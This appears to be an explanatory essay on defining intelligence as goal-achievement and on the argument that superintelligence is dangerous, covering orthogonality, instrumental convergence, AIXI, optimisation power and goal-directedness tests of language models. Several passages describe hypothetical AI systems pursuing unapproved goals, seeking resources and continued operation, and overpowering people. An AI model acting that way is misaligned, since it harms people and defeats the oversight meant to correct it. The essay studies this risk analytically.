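# Intelligence as the ability to choose actions that achieve goals, and its role in the argument that superintelligence is dangerous

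## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

Researchers in artificial intelligence commonly define intelligence as the ability to choose actions that achieve goals. By this definition, a system's intelligence depends on what it can get done, regardless of what it is made of or whether it has inner experience. The definition is also the first step in a well-known argument that superintelligence, meaning machine intelligence far beyond the human level, is dangerous. The argument is roughly that a machine could become extremely good at achieving goals without having goals people would approve of, and that people would then be unable to stop it.

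### Four statements of the definition

John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, gave the shortest version of this definition in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007): "Intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world." He found varying kinds and degrees of it in people, many animals and some machines. The word "computational" limits the definition to what thinking contributes. Money helps a rich man achieve more of his goals than an equally intelligent poor man, but it is not part of his intelligence. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2012), McCarthy tied intelligence to the ability to do certain things, whether a human, a Martian or a mechanism does them.

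Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, writes in *If We Succeed* (2022) that a machine is intelligent to the extent that what it does "can be expected to achieve its objectives". He follows Aristotle, who held that we deliberate about means and take the end as given. Because of the words "can be expected to", the definition judges an action by its likely results rather than its actual ones, so a surgeon who picks the best available operation has chosen intelligently even if the patient dies.

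In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) takes intelligence to be roughly "the capacity for instrumental reasoning", by which he means skill at prediction, planning and working out the means to a given end. An intelligent system needn't reason as we do, and Bostrom allows for systems so alien that nothing in them clearly corresponds to a belief or a desire.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) define intelligence as "the work of predicting the world, and the work of steering the world". Reason's review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, singles out this phrase for criticism. Matthan (2025), in *Humans risk becoming tools in the hands of AI systems*, explains the two parts with everyday examples. We predict when we expect the sun to rise in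 the east, and we steer when we follow directions to a place. Yudkowsky and Soares separate the two because good predictors tend to agree, whereas good steerers may aim for quite different outcomes.

### Why they define intelligence by its work

In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare intelligence to engines. In their example, a physicist asked what an engine is may point to a rocket engine, a combustion engine and a hamster wheel, and then to a rock as something that isn't one. If pressed for a definition, she might say that an engine is anything that turns non-mechanical energy into motion. A definition by internal parts would fail because a rocket and a hamster have almost nothing in common inside. Yudkowsky and Soares think such a definition would fail for intelligence too. The stock market predicts short-term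 share prices and the chess program Stockfish steers play on a chessboard, but neither resembles the other or a brain.

In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, Yudkowsky and Soares also give a practical reason for applying the word "intelligence" to a machine's capabilities, which is that anyone who wants to know what the machine will do to the world needs a word for them. If a machine did science thousands of times faster than the best scientists, they argue, its effects would be enormous even if we decided that it was not "truly" intelligent. They treat the word as a label for something observed but poorly understood. They note that over thirty years humans won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and chimpanzees won none, and that whatever explains this difference deserves a name even before anyone has a theory of it.

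McCarthy was less satisfied, though I think the disagreement is smaller than it looks. When asked whether there was a solid definition of intelligence that didn't refer to human intelligence, he answered "Not yet", because nobody could say in general which computational procedures to call intelligent.

McCarthy wanted to know which mechanisms produce intelligence. Researchers who hope to build it have to ask that question, but forecasting its effects requires knowing less about those mechanisms.

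The definition does not require consciousness, book learning or human likeness. A system with no experiences could be highly intelligent, while a man who has memorised the road atlas may still be bad at getting out of a traffic jam. An intelligent machine need not have our humour, curiosity or affections. Yudkowsky and Soares warn readers against all three associations, but add that people may define the word differently for other purposes.

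### Agents, goals and expected utility

Suppose a woman has a job interview at nine and must choose between the bus and a taxi. In the vocabulary of AI, she is the *agent*, the system that acts, and the streets, traffic and drivers are her *environment*, the world she acts on. Her *policy* is the rule that determines her next action from what she has observed so far, for example "if the board at the stop shows a delay, hail a taxi". Suppose also that getting the job is her *final goal*, something she wants for its own sake. Reaching the office by nine is then an *instrumental goal*, which she wants only as a means to getting the job and would drop if the firm moved the interview to noon.

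A *utility function* gives each outcome a number for how strongly the agent prefers it. Say that arriving on time is worth 100 to her and arriving late 20, and that the taxi fare takes 15 off either outcome. The bus is on time on 80 mornings in a hundred and the taxi on 95. The *expected utility* of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

- Bus: 0.80 × 100 + 0.20 × 20 = 84
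- Taxi: 0.95 × 85 + 0.05 × 5 = 81

She does slightly better by taking the bus. Suppose a second candidate has the same information about the traffic but dreads lateness so much that arriving late is worth −100 to her by bus and −115 by taxi. On average, the bus is then worth 60 to her and the taxi 75, so she should take the taxi. The two women assign the same probabilities but act differently because they want different things.

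Russell traces this way of thinking to the seventeenth century, when Antoine Arnauld proposed maximising the expected value of the outcome. Daniel Bernoulli later replaced external value, such as money, with utility. In the twentieth century John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, an observer can treat it as maximising expected utility, even if the agent never does the calculation. One condition is that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. People do not reliably choose as the theory recommends. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon point out in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) that it is a standard for good decisions and a poor guide to human behaviour.

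The arithmetic makes the word "goal" look easier to define than it is. Russell's agents include corporations, nations and even thermostats, and it is odd to say that a thermostat wants a warm room. Matuschak's *Rich Sutton* summarises an answer that the computer scientist Richard Sutton borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a system has a goal when its behaviour is easier to understand through its outcomes than through its mechanism. It is useful for someone living in a house to think of the thermostat as trying to hold a temperature, but a technician repairing it does better to think about the wiring. On this account, whether a system has a goal depends partly on the observer, and the definition is still good enough for predicting behaviour.

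### From Turing to the 2025 book

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) traces the worry about superintelligent machines back to Alan Turing. In a 1951 lecture in Manchester, which Russell quotes, Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip us and that "at some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take ...". In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, it would design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would show certain "basic drives" unless someone explicitly counteracted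 them. Bostrom developed the idea in a 2012 paper and in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and Yudkowsky and Soares published their own book in September 2025.

### The five premises

These writers arrange the argument differently, but its main steps are these:

1. Intelligence, in the relevant sense, is the capacity to select actions that achieve goals.
2. Machines can come to have far more of it than people.
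3. Having it does not fix which goals a system has.
4. For many goals, effective action includes steps harmful to people.
5. A system much better at selecting actions would prevail over people where their goals conflict.

The conclusion is that building such a system without the right goals is dangerous.

Premise 1 stipulates a meaning for "intelligence" so that the word keeps the same meaning throughout the argument. Müller and Cannon reconstruct the argument with only two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They object that "intelligence" means an all-round, humanlike ability in one premise and mere skill at finding means to an end in the other, which would make the argument invalid. Fixing the definition at the start avoids this problem, but the claims about surpassing and defeating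 people must then hold for skill at achieving goals, without relying on our picture of a brilliant person.

Premise 2 is a claim about what is possible, not when it will happen. Russell asks what evidence could show that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain, and he points to the advantages computers already have in speed, memory and input bandwidth. Chess programs show that machines can far surpass us in one domain, but not that they will do so in every domain. In 2022, Russell thought that general-purpose AI still needed conceptual breakthroughs whose timing nobody could predict. He also rejects the idea that intelligence falls on a single scale, since a search engine has an excellent memory but cannot plan, while a chess program is the reverse.

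Bostrom defines a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains ...", a definition Müller and Cannon quote from his 2014 book. It does not require a single scale of intelligence, and it leaves open how the intellect works and whether it is conscious. Yudkowsky and Soares set a higher bar in *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), where they assume that neither individuals nor real groups of people can compete with a superintelligence in any practically important domain. They defend this assumption separately in their book.

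This difference matters for the Reason review's complaint that the authors build their conclusion into their definition of intelligence. The complaint seems too strong when applied to "predicting and steering", since knowing that a system steers well doesn't tell us where it is going. It is more convincing when applied to their definition of superintelligence. If people by definition cannot compete with such a system, premise 5 follows almost automatically, and the main question becomes whether anyone could build a machine that meets the definition. Bostrom's wording requires a further argument that better thinking would lead to victory in a conflict.

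Premise 3 is close to what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Premise 4 draws on instrumental convergence, the claim that the same means, such as resources and continued operation, are useful for many different final goals. Neither premise involves malice. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares described AIs that do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, with human deaths as a side effect.

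The argument assumes that the systems it concerns pursue goals. A system could be able to achieve goals without having any, just as a taxi driver can know how to reach every address without currently going anywhere. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for this assumption separately, on the ground that stubbornly pursuing goals is useful for a wide range of tasks.

The conclusion is also conditional, since it leaves open how likely a superintelligence is to have the wrong goals. Russell expects trouble from the objectives people put into machines, because we cannot state what we want completely and correctly. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it from training. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think training shapes a system's behaviour without reliably giving it the drives its makers intended. They rely on this further claim to get from "dangerous"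 to "everyone dies". MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not intervene aggressively and soon. Someone could accept all five premises and still think that figure far too high.

Superintelligence could be dangerous even if the argument's premises are false. Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would confer and the lower barriers to creating dangerous technologies. On his account, people could cause a catastrophe using machines that did exactly as they were told.

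## How to measure the ability to achieve goals

Premises 2 and 5 compare machines with people. To check them, we need a way to tell which of two systems is better at choosing actions that achieve goals, and perhaps by how much. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed averaging a system's success over every environment that a computer could simulate. Yudkowsky proposed measuring how few of the possible outcomes would satisfy the system's goals at least as well as the one it achieved.

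### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions from psychologists and other experts and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then gave each part of the sentence a mathematical form.

The agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent replies with an action. The agent isn't told the rules or the goal, so it has to learn what to do from the rewards, much as a dog learns a trick from treats. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the player should always guess one head, since that happens half the time. A good player who saw both coins keep landing heads would switch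 to two.

The universal intelligence of an agent is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, which the formula represents by its policy.
- μ is an environment. The sum Σ runs over all computable environments, meaning those a computer program could simulate, as long as the total reward on offer never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
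- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Mathematicians call this its Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of program halves it.

Which of two agents is better can depend on how much we value early rewards. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every cycle, while another spends 80 cycles exploring at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the second leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter did not want to choose a discount rate for everyone, so they cap the total reward and let each environment spread it over time in its own way.

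The environments need weights because infinitely many of them can't have equal shares of a finite total. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, someone asked in an intelligence test what comes next after 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, even though a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Under these weights, an agent that expects simple patterns will do well on average.

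The resulting ranking is sensible in easy cases. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is one environment with a small weight. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher. A program that also looks two steps ahead would do even better, because it would give up a small reward now for a larger one next turn.

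### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter had already defined the agent that maximises this score, which he named AIXI. It starts with every computable environment and gives each the weight 2^(−K). After each observation, it raises the weight of the environments that made the observation likely and lowers the weight of the others. It then calculates the expected total reward of each available action, taking into account every way the future could unfold, and chooses the action with the highest total. The woman choosing between the bus and the taxi did the same kind of calculation, but with two actions and one uncertain fact instead of every world that a program could describe.

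Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K. To be sure that a program is the shortest one for an environment, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and no general method can identify all of them. Even if we knew the values of K, the calculation over all possible futures would take too long to be practical.

Nobody can calculate an agent's exact universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter accept this and compare their definition to the mathematical definition of randomness. A sequence is random if it has no pattern, and although no finite set of tests can prove that a sequence has none, statisticians use the definition to judge which tests are good. On this view, universal intelligence is a standard for practical tests to approximate.

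### How the choice of programming language changes the score

The length of the shortest program, K, depends on the language the program is written in, and so on the choice of *reference machine*, the idealised computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter describe K as "nearly independent" of this choice because a translator of fixed length lets one machine run another's programs. Switching machines therefore adds at most the translator's length to any K.

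A fixed number of extra bits is a small matter when K is in the millions. But K sits in an exponent, so ten extra bits cut an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. Suppose there were only three environments, and two agents, A and B, earned the following rewards in them:

| Environment | A's reward | B's reward | Weight on machine 1 | Weight on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1/2 (K = 1) | 1/2 (K = 1) |
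| Second | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1/4 (K = 2) | 1/16 (K = 4) |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1/8 (K = 3) | 1/32 (K = 5) |

On machine 1, B is the more intelligent agent:

- A: 0.9/2 + 0.2/4 + 0.2/8 = 0.525
- B: 0.5/2 + 0.8/4 + 0.9/8 = 0.563

On machine 2, A is well ahead:

- A: 0.9/2 + 0.2/16 + 0.2/32 = 0.469
- B: 0.5/2 + 0.8/16 + 0.9/32 = 0.328

The agents behave identically in both calculations. Two extra bits on two of the environments were enough to reverse the ranking.

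Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is biased unless the choice of reference machine is restricted. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that if AIXI uses an unlucky reference machine, its score on an ordinary one can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. They also proved that any policy a computer could follow, even doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the highest possible if the reference machine is chosen to favor it.

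The proof uses what Leike and Hutter call the *dogmatic prior*. A prior is the set of weights that an agent gives to the possible environments before it has seen anything. For example, if the policy is "do nothing", they define an environment that looks ordinary as long as the agent does nothing. Once the agent does anything else, the environment gives zero reward forever, a state they call hell. They then choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program, so that AIXI starts out nearly certain that it is in this environment.

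Suppose AIXI gives the environment with the threat 100 times the weight of the usual mixture of environments. If it acts, it expects a reward of 0 with probability 100/101 and at most 1 otherwise, so acting is worth at most about 0.01. If doing nothing yields even 0.05, AIXI will do nothing. Experience never corrects this mistake, because as long as AIXI does nothing, it sees the same things whether or not the threat is real.

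We can replace "do nothing" with any other computable policy. If we choose a terrible one, AIXI will follow it and do terribly by ordinary standards. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, AIXI has to predict a sequence of bits and sticks to a policy that gets only a third of them right, which is worse than tossing a coin. If we score policies with the dogmatic weights instead, the favoured policy scores near the top, because those weights are mostly on a world that punishes any deviation from it.

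Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these reference machines are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory account of what a natural one would be. They report that Markus Müller tried in 2010 to find one by looking at how easily machines simulate one another, and that the solution he was looking for does not exist. Another idea is to allow only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. The rigged machines may also be closer to ordinary ones than they seem. With odds of 100 to 1, a seven-bit translator is enough to run ordinary programs on the rigged machine. The translator in the other direction has to describe the favoured policy, but a policy such as "do nothing" has a short description.

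Much of the theory still holds. Once people agree on a reference machine, every agent has a definite score, and the AIXI built on that machine has the highest. AIXI still learns to predict the rewards of the policy it actually follows. In some worlds where no mistake is permanent, an agent of this kind approaches the best possible performance if it looks ever further ahead. A bad choice of machine also does much less harm to a system that only predicts a sequence, because the system sees the right answer whatever it guessed, and the number of extra errors is limited.

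Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to a lack of exploration. Adding exploration helps: Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp eventually comes close to the best achievable reward on average, whatever the reference machine. But to do so, it must try actions it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by falling into a trap, because the best achievable reward there is low and easy to reach. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a *relative* theory of intelligence. This rules out an objective scale that covers all computable worlds, but one system could still be better than another in the world we live in.

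### Yudkowsky's optimisation power

In Legg and Hutter's framework, the goal is always to collect the environment's reward. This makes their measure poorly suited to an argument about machines with their own goals. A machine whose only goal was to grow tulips, and which ignored the reward, would score badly however good it was at growing them. Yudkowsky's measure, from his 2008 blog post *Measuring Optimization Power*, uses the system's own preferences instead.

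To measure a system's optimisation power, we count how many of the possible outcomes are at least as good, by the system's own preferences, as the one it achieved. We then divide the total number of possible outcomes by that count and take the base-2 logarithm, which gives the optimisation power in bits.

A gardener with ten beds can plant each with either tulips or leeks, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible gardens. If she ends up with the one she likes best, her outcome is in the best 1 in 1,024 and she scores 10 bits. If she likes three others just as much, her outcome is in the best 4 in 1,024, or 1 in 256, and she scores 8 bits. Each additional bit halves the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one she got. Yudkowsky uses logarithms because the raw numbers are huge. For example, you would have to shuffle the letters of a book far more than a trillion times to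 get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

The score depends on which outcomes we list. If the gardener could also have left any bed bare, there are 3^10 = 59,049 possible gardens, and the same favourite garden scores 15.8 bits instead of 10. Readers who commented on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that some lists are infinite, such as the list of candidates when the task is to find the shortest program that does some job.

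The measurement also depends on knowing what the system wants. If the gardener loves tulips and fills all ten beds with them, she scores 10 bits. A neighbour who believes she wanted leeks would judge every possible garden to be at least as good as the one she got, and would give her 0. The opposite mistake is to invent a preference to fit whatever happened. Any particular sequence of 30 coin tosses has a chance of about one in a billion, so we could credit 30 bits to a mind that wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky answers that we should suppose such a mind exists only if doing so shortens our description of events. Here it doesn't, because stating the preference takes as long as listing the tosses.

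One of the readers' harder objections compared two tasks that each require ten million bits of output. The first is to make all the bits the same. Only two outputs do this, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. The second is to produce a sound file of a pleasant song. Far more outputs would do, so the score is lower, but most of us would say the song takes more intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy because we see the short solution at once, and that it would be harder for someone trying outputs at random. That seems right as a defence of the arithmetic, but it also means that the number of bits can be a poor guide to how clever a feat seems to us.

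Another reader imagined a village idiot who knows the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can bring about many more of the outcomes he wants than Einstein could, but nobody would call him more intelligent. In the next day's post, *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, Yudkowsky in effect addressed such cases by dividing optimisation power by the resources used. "Cross-domain" in the title means that the skill must also carry over from one kind of problem to another, which excludes Deep Blue. Ray Kurzweil's definition, which Yudkowsky quotes in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, also refers to the use of limited resources, including time. Legg and Hutter's formula has no term for resources, and AIXI uses unlimited computation. Dividing by resources requires deciding what counts as a resource. If the bank password counts, as it presumably would, it is hard to say why a chemist's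 training should not.

For the argument about danger, the most telling objection to optimisation power is that it measures how well a system did by its own preferences and leaves out the side effects, which are what would harm everyone else. A machine whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next toss can never score more than about 1 bit, because the coin would have landed tails about half the time anyway. Its score stays that low even if it vaporises the coin and then builds a vast structure around the sun to power its checks that the coin is gone.

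Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate exact optimisation power for most real problems. He offers his measure as an ideal to compare practical methods with, as Legg and Hutter do with theirs.

### When a system has a goal at all

Yudkowsky's measure makes sense only for a system that wants something. On Dennett's view, which Sutton adopts, a thermostat has a goal if talking about the goal helps us predict what it does. Yudkowsky adds that this doesn't help if a shorter description predicts just as much. For example, there is no point in saying that a coin *wants* to land heads if we can say "it always lands heads." It is more useful to say that a thermostat has a goal. The heating runs for longer if someone opens a window and for less time if the sun comes in. We may not be able to predict when it will switch on and off, but we can still predict that the room will end up near 20 degrees.

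Yudkowsky notes that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need the idea of goals even to describe humans, because it could model our brains the way we model a clock.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a numerical measure. In their example, a mouse in a corridor with cheese at one end walks towards the cheese 80% of the time. They model a mouse that pursues cheese with a given degree of competence and otherwise acts as randomly as possible. They adjust the competence until the model predicts the mouse's behaviour as well as it can, then measure how much better its predictions are than a coin toss.

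MacDermott and colleagues score predictions by the average natural logarithm of the probability given to what the mouse did, so a perfect prediction scores 0. The model scores −0.50 and the coin toss −0.69, and the difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum here. A mouse that always ran away from it would score the same, because its behavior is equally hard to attribute to chance. They also prove that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect, so a thermostat with its wires cut scores zero for warming the room.

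As with optimisation power, a system's goal-directedness score depends on what we choose to look at. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the top score if we suppose its goal is to perform those actions. MacDermott and colleagues note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would tell us little for this reason. But if we overlook the system's real goal, the score will be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments in a small grid world with a cliff, not on language models, and found that the score fell towards zero as the agent's moves became more random.

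The mouse's 80% could mean that the mouse is half-hearted or has a poor sense of smell. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate the two by measuring how much of its ability a model uses. Its formula takes the model's actual result and the result the model would get by using its abilities fully, subtracts the result of acting at random from each, and divides the first difference by the second. A score of 1 means that the model did as well as it could.

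In one of their tasks, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but every measurement was slightly off, so a careful builder would take several. The researchers separately tested how accurately the model could estimate a block's height, and used this to simulate the tower it should have been able to build. If a random tower averages 15 cm, the simulated tower 17.5 cm and the model's actual tower 16.5 cm, then the actual tower is 1.5 cm taller than the random one and the simulated tower is 2.5 cm taller. The model's goal-directedness is 1.5 divided by 2.5, or 0.6.

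Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not use their abilities fully, even in tasks with five blocks or fewer. Models often took too few measurements. Most estimated heights reasonably well when that was the only task, but much worse when it was one step in a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and the researchers couldn't rule out that these two had reached it. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only a little.

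These models are now old, and the researchers had to leave out "thinking" models, which kept inventing the environment's replies. The results therefore provide little evidence of how today's systems would score. But they show that a model can have an ability and not tend to use it, which a score for success alone would hide.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports mixed results for a single language-model agent. Its behaviour held up when the researchers changed the environment without making the task harder, and it could handle goals that were only a means to something else. But it was sensitive to the difficulty of the task and to irrelevant objects that looked like goals. An agent that is distracted in this way can still have a goal, but knowing the goal is less useful for predicting what it will do. The researchers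 also looked for information about the goal in the agent's internal activations, because behaviour alone can't always show whether an agent lacks the ability or the goal.

Both studies of language models tested goals that the experimenters had assigned. A high score would show that a model pursues the goals it is given, but the argument about danger mostly concerns goals that nobody assigned. To test for such goals, researchers would need to guess what they might be or have a way to find them inside the system.

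### What the argument needs from a measure

Premises 2 and 5 only require a comparison between machines and people, so the argument does not need a score for every possible agent. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), writing about an intelligence explosion, adopt Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition, which can be useful even if the formula behind it has no privileged reference machine.

In the toy case, the ranking of A and B depended on the weights because each did better than the other in at least one environment. If a third agent, C, earns 0.95, 0.9 and 0.95 in the three environments, it scores 0.819 on machine 1 and 0.561 on machine 2, higher than A and B on both. C would also rank first under any other positive weights, and so on any reference machine, because it does better than A and B in every environment.

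Over all computable environments, though, no agent can do at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere, as C does. Leike and Hutter prove that for any policy there is some environment that rewards it and punishes a given rival. The comparison therefore works only for a limited set of environments, and we have to specify which ones. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence specifies "virtually all domains of interest". For the argument that superintelligence is dangerous, these would be the domains that decide a conflict, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion and strategy. If a machine were better than people in all of those, it would score higher overall however we weighted them.

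A machine that was better in most domains and worse in one or two would be harder to rank, because its rank would again depend on the weights, and the right weights would depend on what the conflict was about. A large lead in several domains might make up for a weakness in another, but only if the machine could use its strengths to get around that weakness. We can't learn whether it could from an average score. For example, a machine that designs excellent weapons but can't persuade anyone to build them may be less of a threat than its average suggests.

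The size of the gap is also difficult to judge from either scale. A system with 20 bits of optimisation power hit a target 1,024 times smaller than one with 10 bits, but that doesn't make it twice as intelligent or 1,024 times as likely to win a conflict. Universal intelligence scores lie between 0 and 1, and the formula doesn't specify how large a difference would be decisive. Supporting premise 5 therefore requires evidence about what happens when a more capable system and a less capable one have different goals.

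## How this definition differs from IQ and from adaptability

When people talk about measuring intelligence, they usually mean IQ, and many psychologists define intelligence as the ability to learn or adapt. People with a high IQ, or who learn and adapt well, also tend to be better at achieving goals. A machine can be strong in one of these three respects and weak in the others, so a premise about intelligence may be true under one definition and false under the others.

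### What an IQ score measures

The French psychologist Alfred Binet developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905. According to Legg and Hutter, it consisted of 30 short tasks, such as counting coins, naming parts of the body and remembering digits, and Binet compared each child's result with those of other children the same age. Lewis Terman had to revise the test for his English version because the French age norms didn't fit American children.

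The psychologist William Stern devised the intelligence quotient by dividing a child's mental age by the child's real age. Terman later multiplied the result by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Psychologists have since stopped using mental age, which never made sense for adults. They now set the average of a comparison group to 100 and, in the United States, usually set one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread, to 15 points. On that scale, about one person in six scores above 115, and about one in 740 scores above 145.

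An IQ is a person's rank in a group, expressed as a number. On the American scale, only about one person in eight billion, or roughly one person alive today, would score above 195, so an "IQ of 1,000" would be meaningless for a machine far beyond the human level. We could rank machines against each other instead, but Legg and Hutter point out that some might outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and that the comparison group would change with every advance in technology.

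IQ tests work well for people. Scores are stable over time and predict how someone will do at school. Testing also showed that people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than average to be good at spatial puzzles. Charles Spearman called what these abilities have in common the *g factor*, for general intelligence, and psychologists estimate it from a person's scores on several tests. Some psychologists define intelligence as g.

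Raymond Cattell later distinguished *fluid* intelligence, the flexible ability to deal with new problems, from *crystallised* intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has built up. An adolescent may have as much fluid intelligence as an adult but usually has less crystallised intelligence. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory combines this distinction with g in a three-level hierarchy. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the hierarchy as having g at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning, short-term memory and visual processing below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. One list of the broad abilities has 16 entries, including the sense of smell.

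Some psychologists reject the hierarchy. Howard Gardner argued that linguistic, musical, spatial and other abilities are separate enough to count as different intelligences.

### What IQ leaves out

An IQ test gives everyone the same goal, which is to answer the questions correctly. The score doesn't measure what a person wants from life or how good she is at getting it. The psychologist Robert Sternberg preferred to speak of "successful intelligence", meaning skill at achieving whatever you want, whether that is good grades or a career in basketball. This is close to the functional definition, and a person with an ordinary IQ could have plenty of it.

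IQ tests also rely on the fact that, in people, doing well at tasks such as continuing a number sequence is a sign of being good at much else. Legg and Hutter observe that a computer could be nothing more than a collection of special-purpose programs for common IQ questions. It might get a respectable score and be nearly useless at anything else.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make the same point about language models, which already score above the human average on such tests. They argue that skill at the puzzles correlates, at best, with a wider set of abilities in one species, humans.

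### Scoring machines on the human hierarchy

The most ambitious attempt to use the human framework for machines came from Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and they define it as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from CHC theory, adapted tests that psychologists use on people, and gave each ability a tenth of the total. A system that scores 100% has reached AGI. They applied this to two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

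| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The two zeros for storage mean that neither model could retain anything new. One sample question asks the system to recall an address the user mentioned earlier that day. Both models lost points on retrieval because they made things up. A question that tests for this asks how Napoleon won his South African campaign, which never happened.

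Hendrycks and colleagues think such gaps are easy to overlook because developers work around them. For example, a model that can't store memories can reread a very long record of the conversation. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" and expect rereading to fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context.

Both models are now old, so the totals are less useful than the method. The method gives much less weight to choosing actions than the functional definition does. Hendrycks and colleagues describe planning as devising a sequence of actions to achieve a specific goal. It is one of five skills under on-the-spot reasoning, which is one of ten abilities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition leaves out autonomous agency and doesn't specify whether it is enough for a system to perform well when prompted. A system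 could perhaps score 100% by answering every question without ever starting anything on its own.

The same paper raises the question of whether a test item measures the same thing in a machine as in a person. A century of research on people can't settle that. We would have to find out whether machines that do well on one ability tend to do well on others, and why. Hendrycks and colleagues cite some evidence that they do. Studies from 2024 by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues found that many abilities of AI systems improve together as the computation used in training increases. But that could happen without any general ability inside the systems, just as children's shoe sizes and vocabularies increase together because both increase with age.

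Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding up the ten scores, because a strength can then make up for a complete failure elsewhere. He replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

AGI_p = ((1/n) × Σ s_i^p)^(1/p)

Here s_i is the score on ability i, n is the number of abilities, and p determines how heavily weak areas count. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. Suppose one system scores 50 on each of two abilities, while another scores 90 and 10. Both average 50. With p at −1, the balanced system still gets 50, but the uneven one drops to 18.

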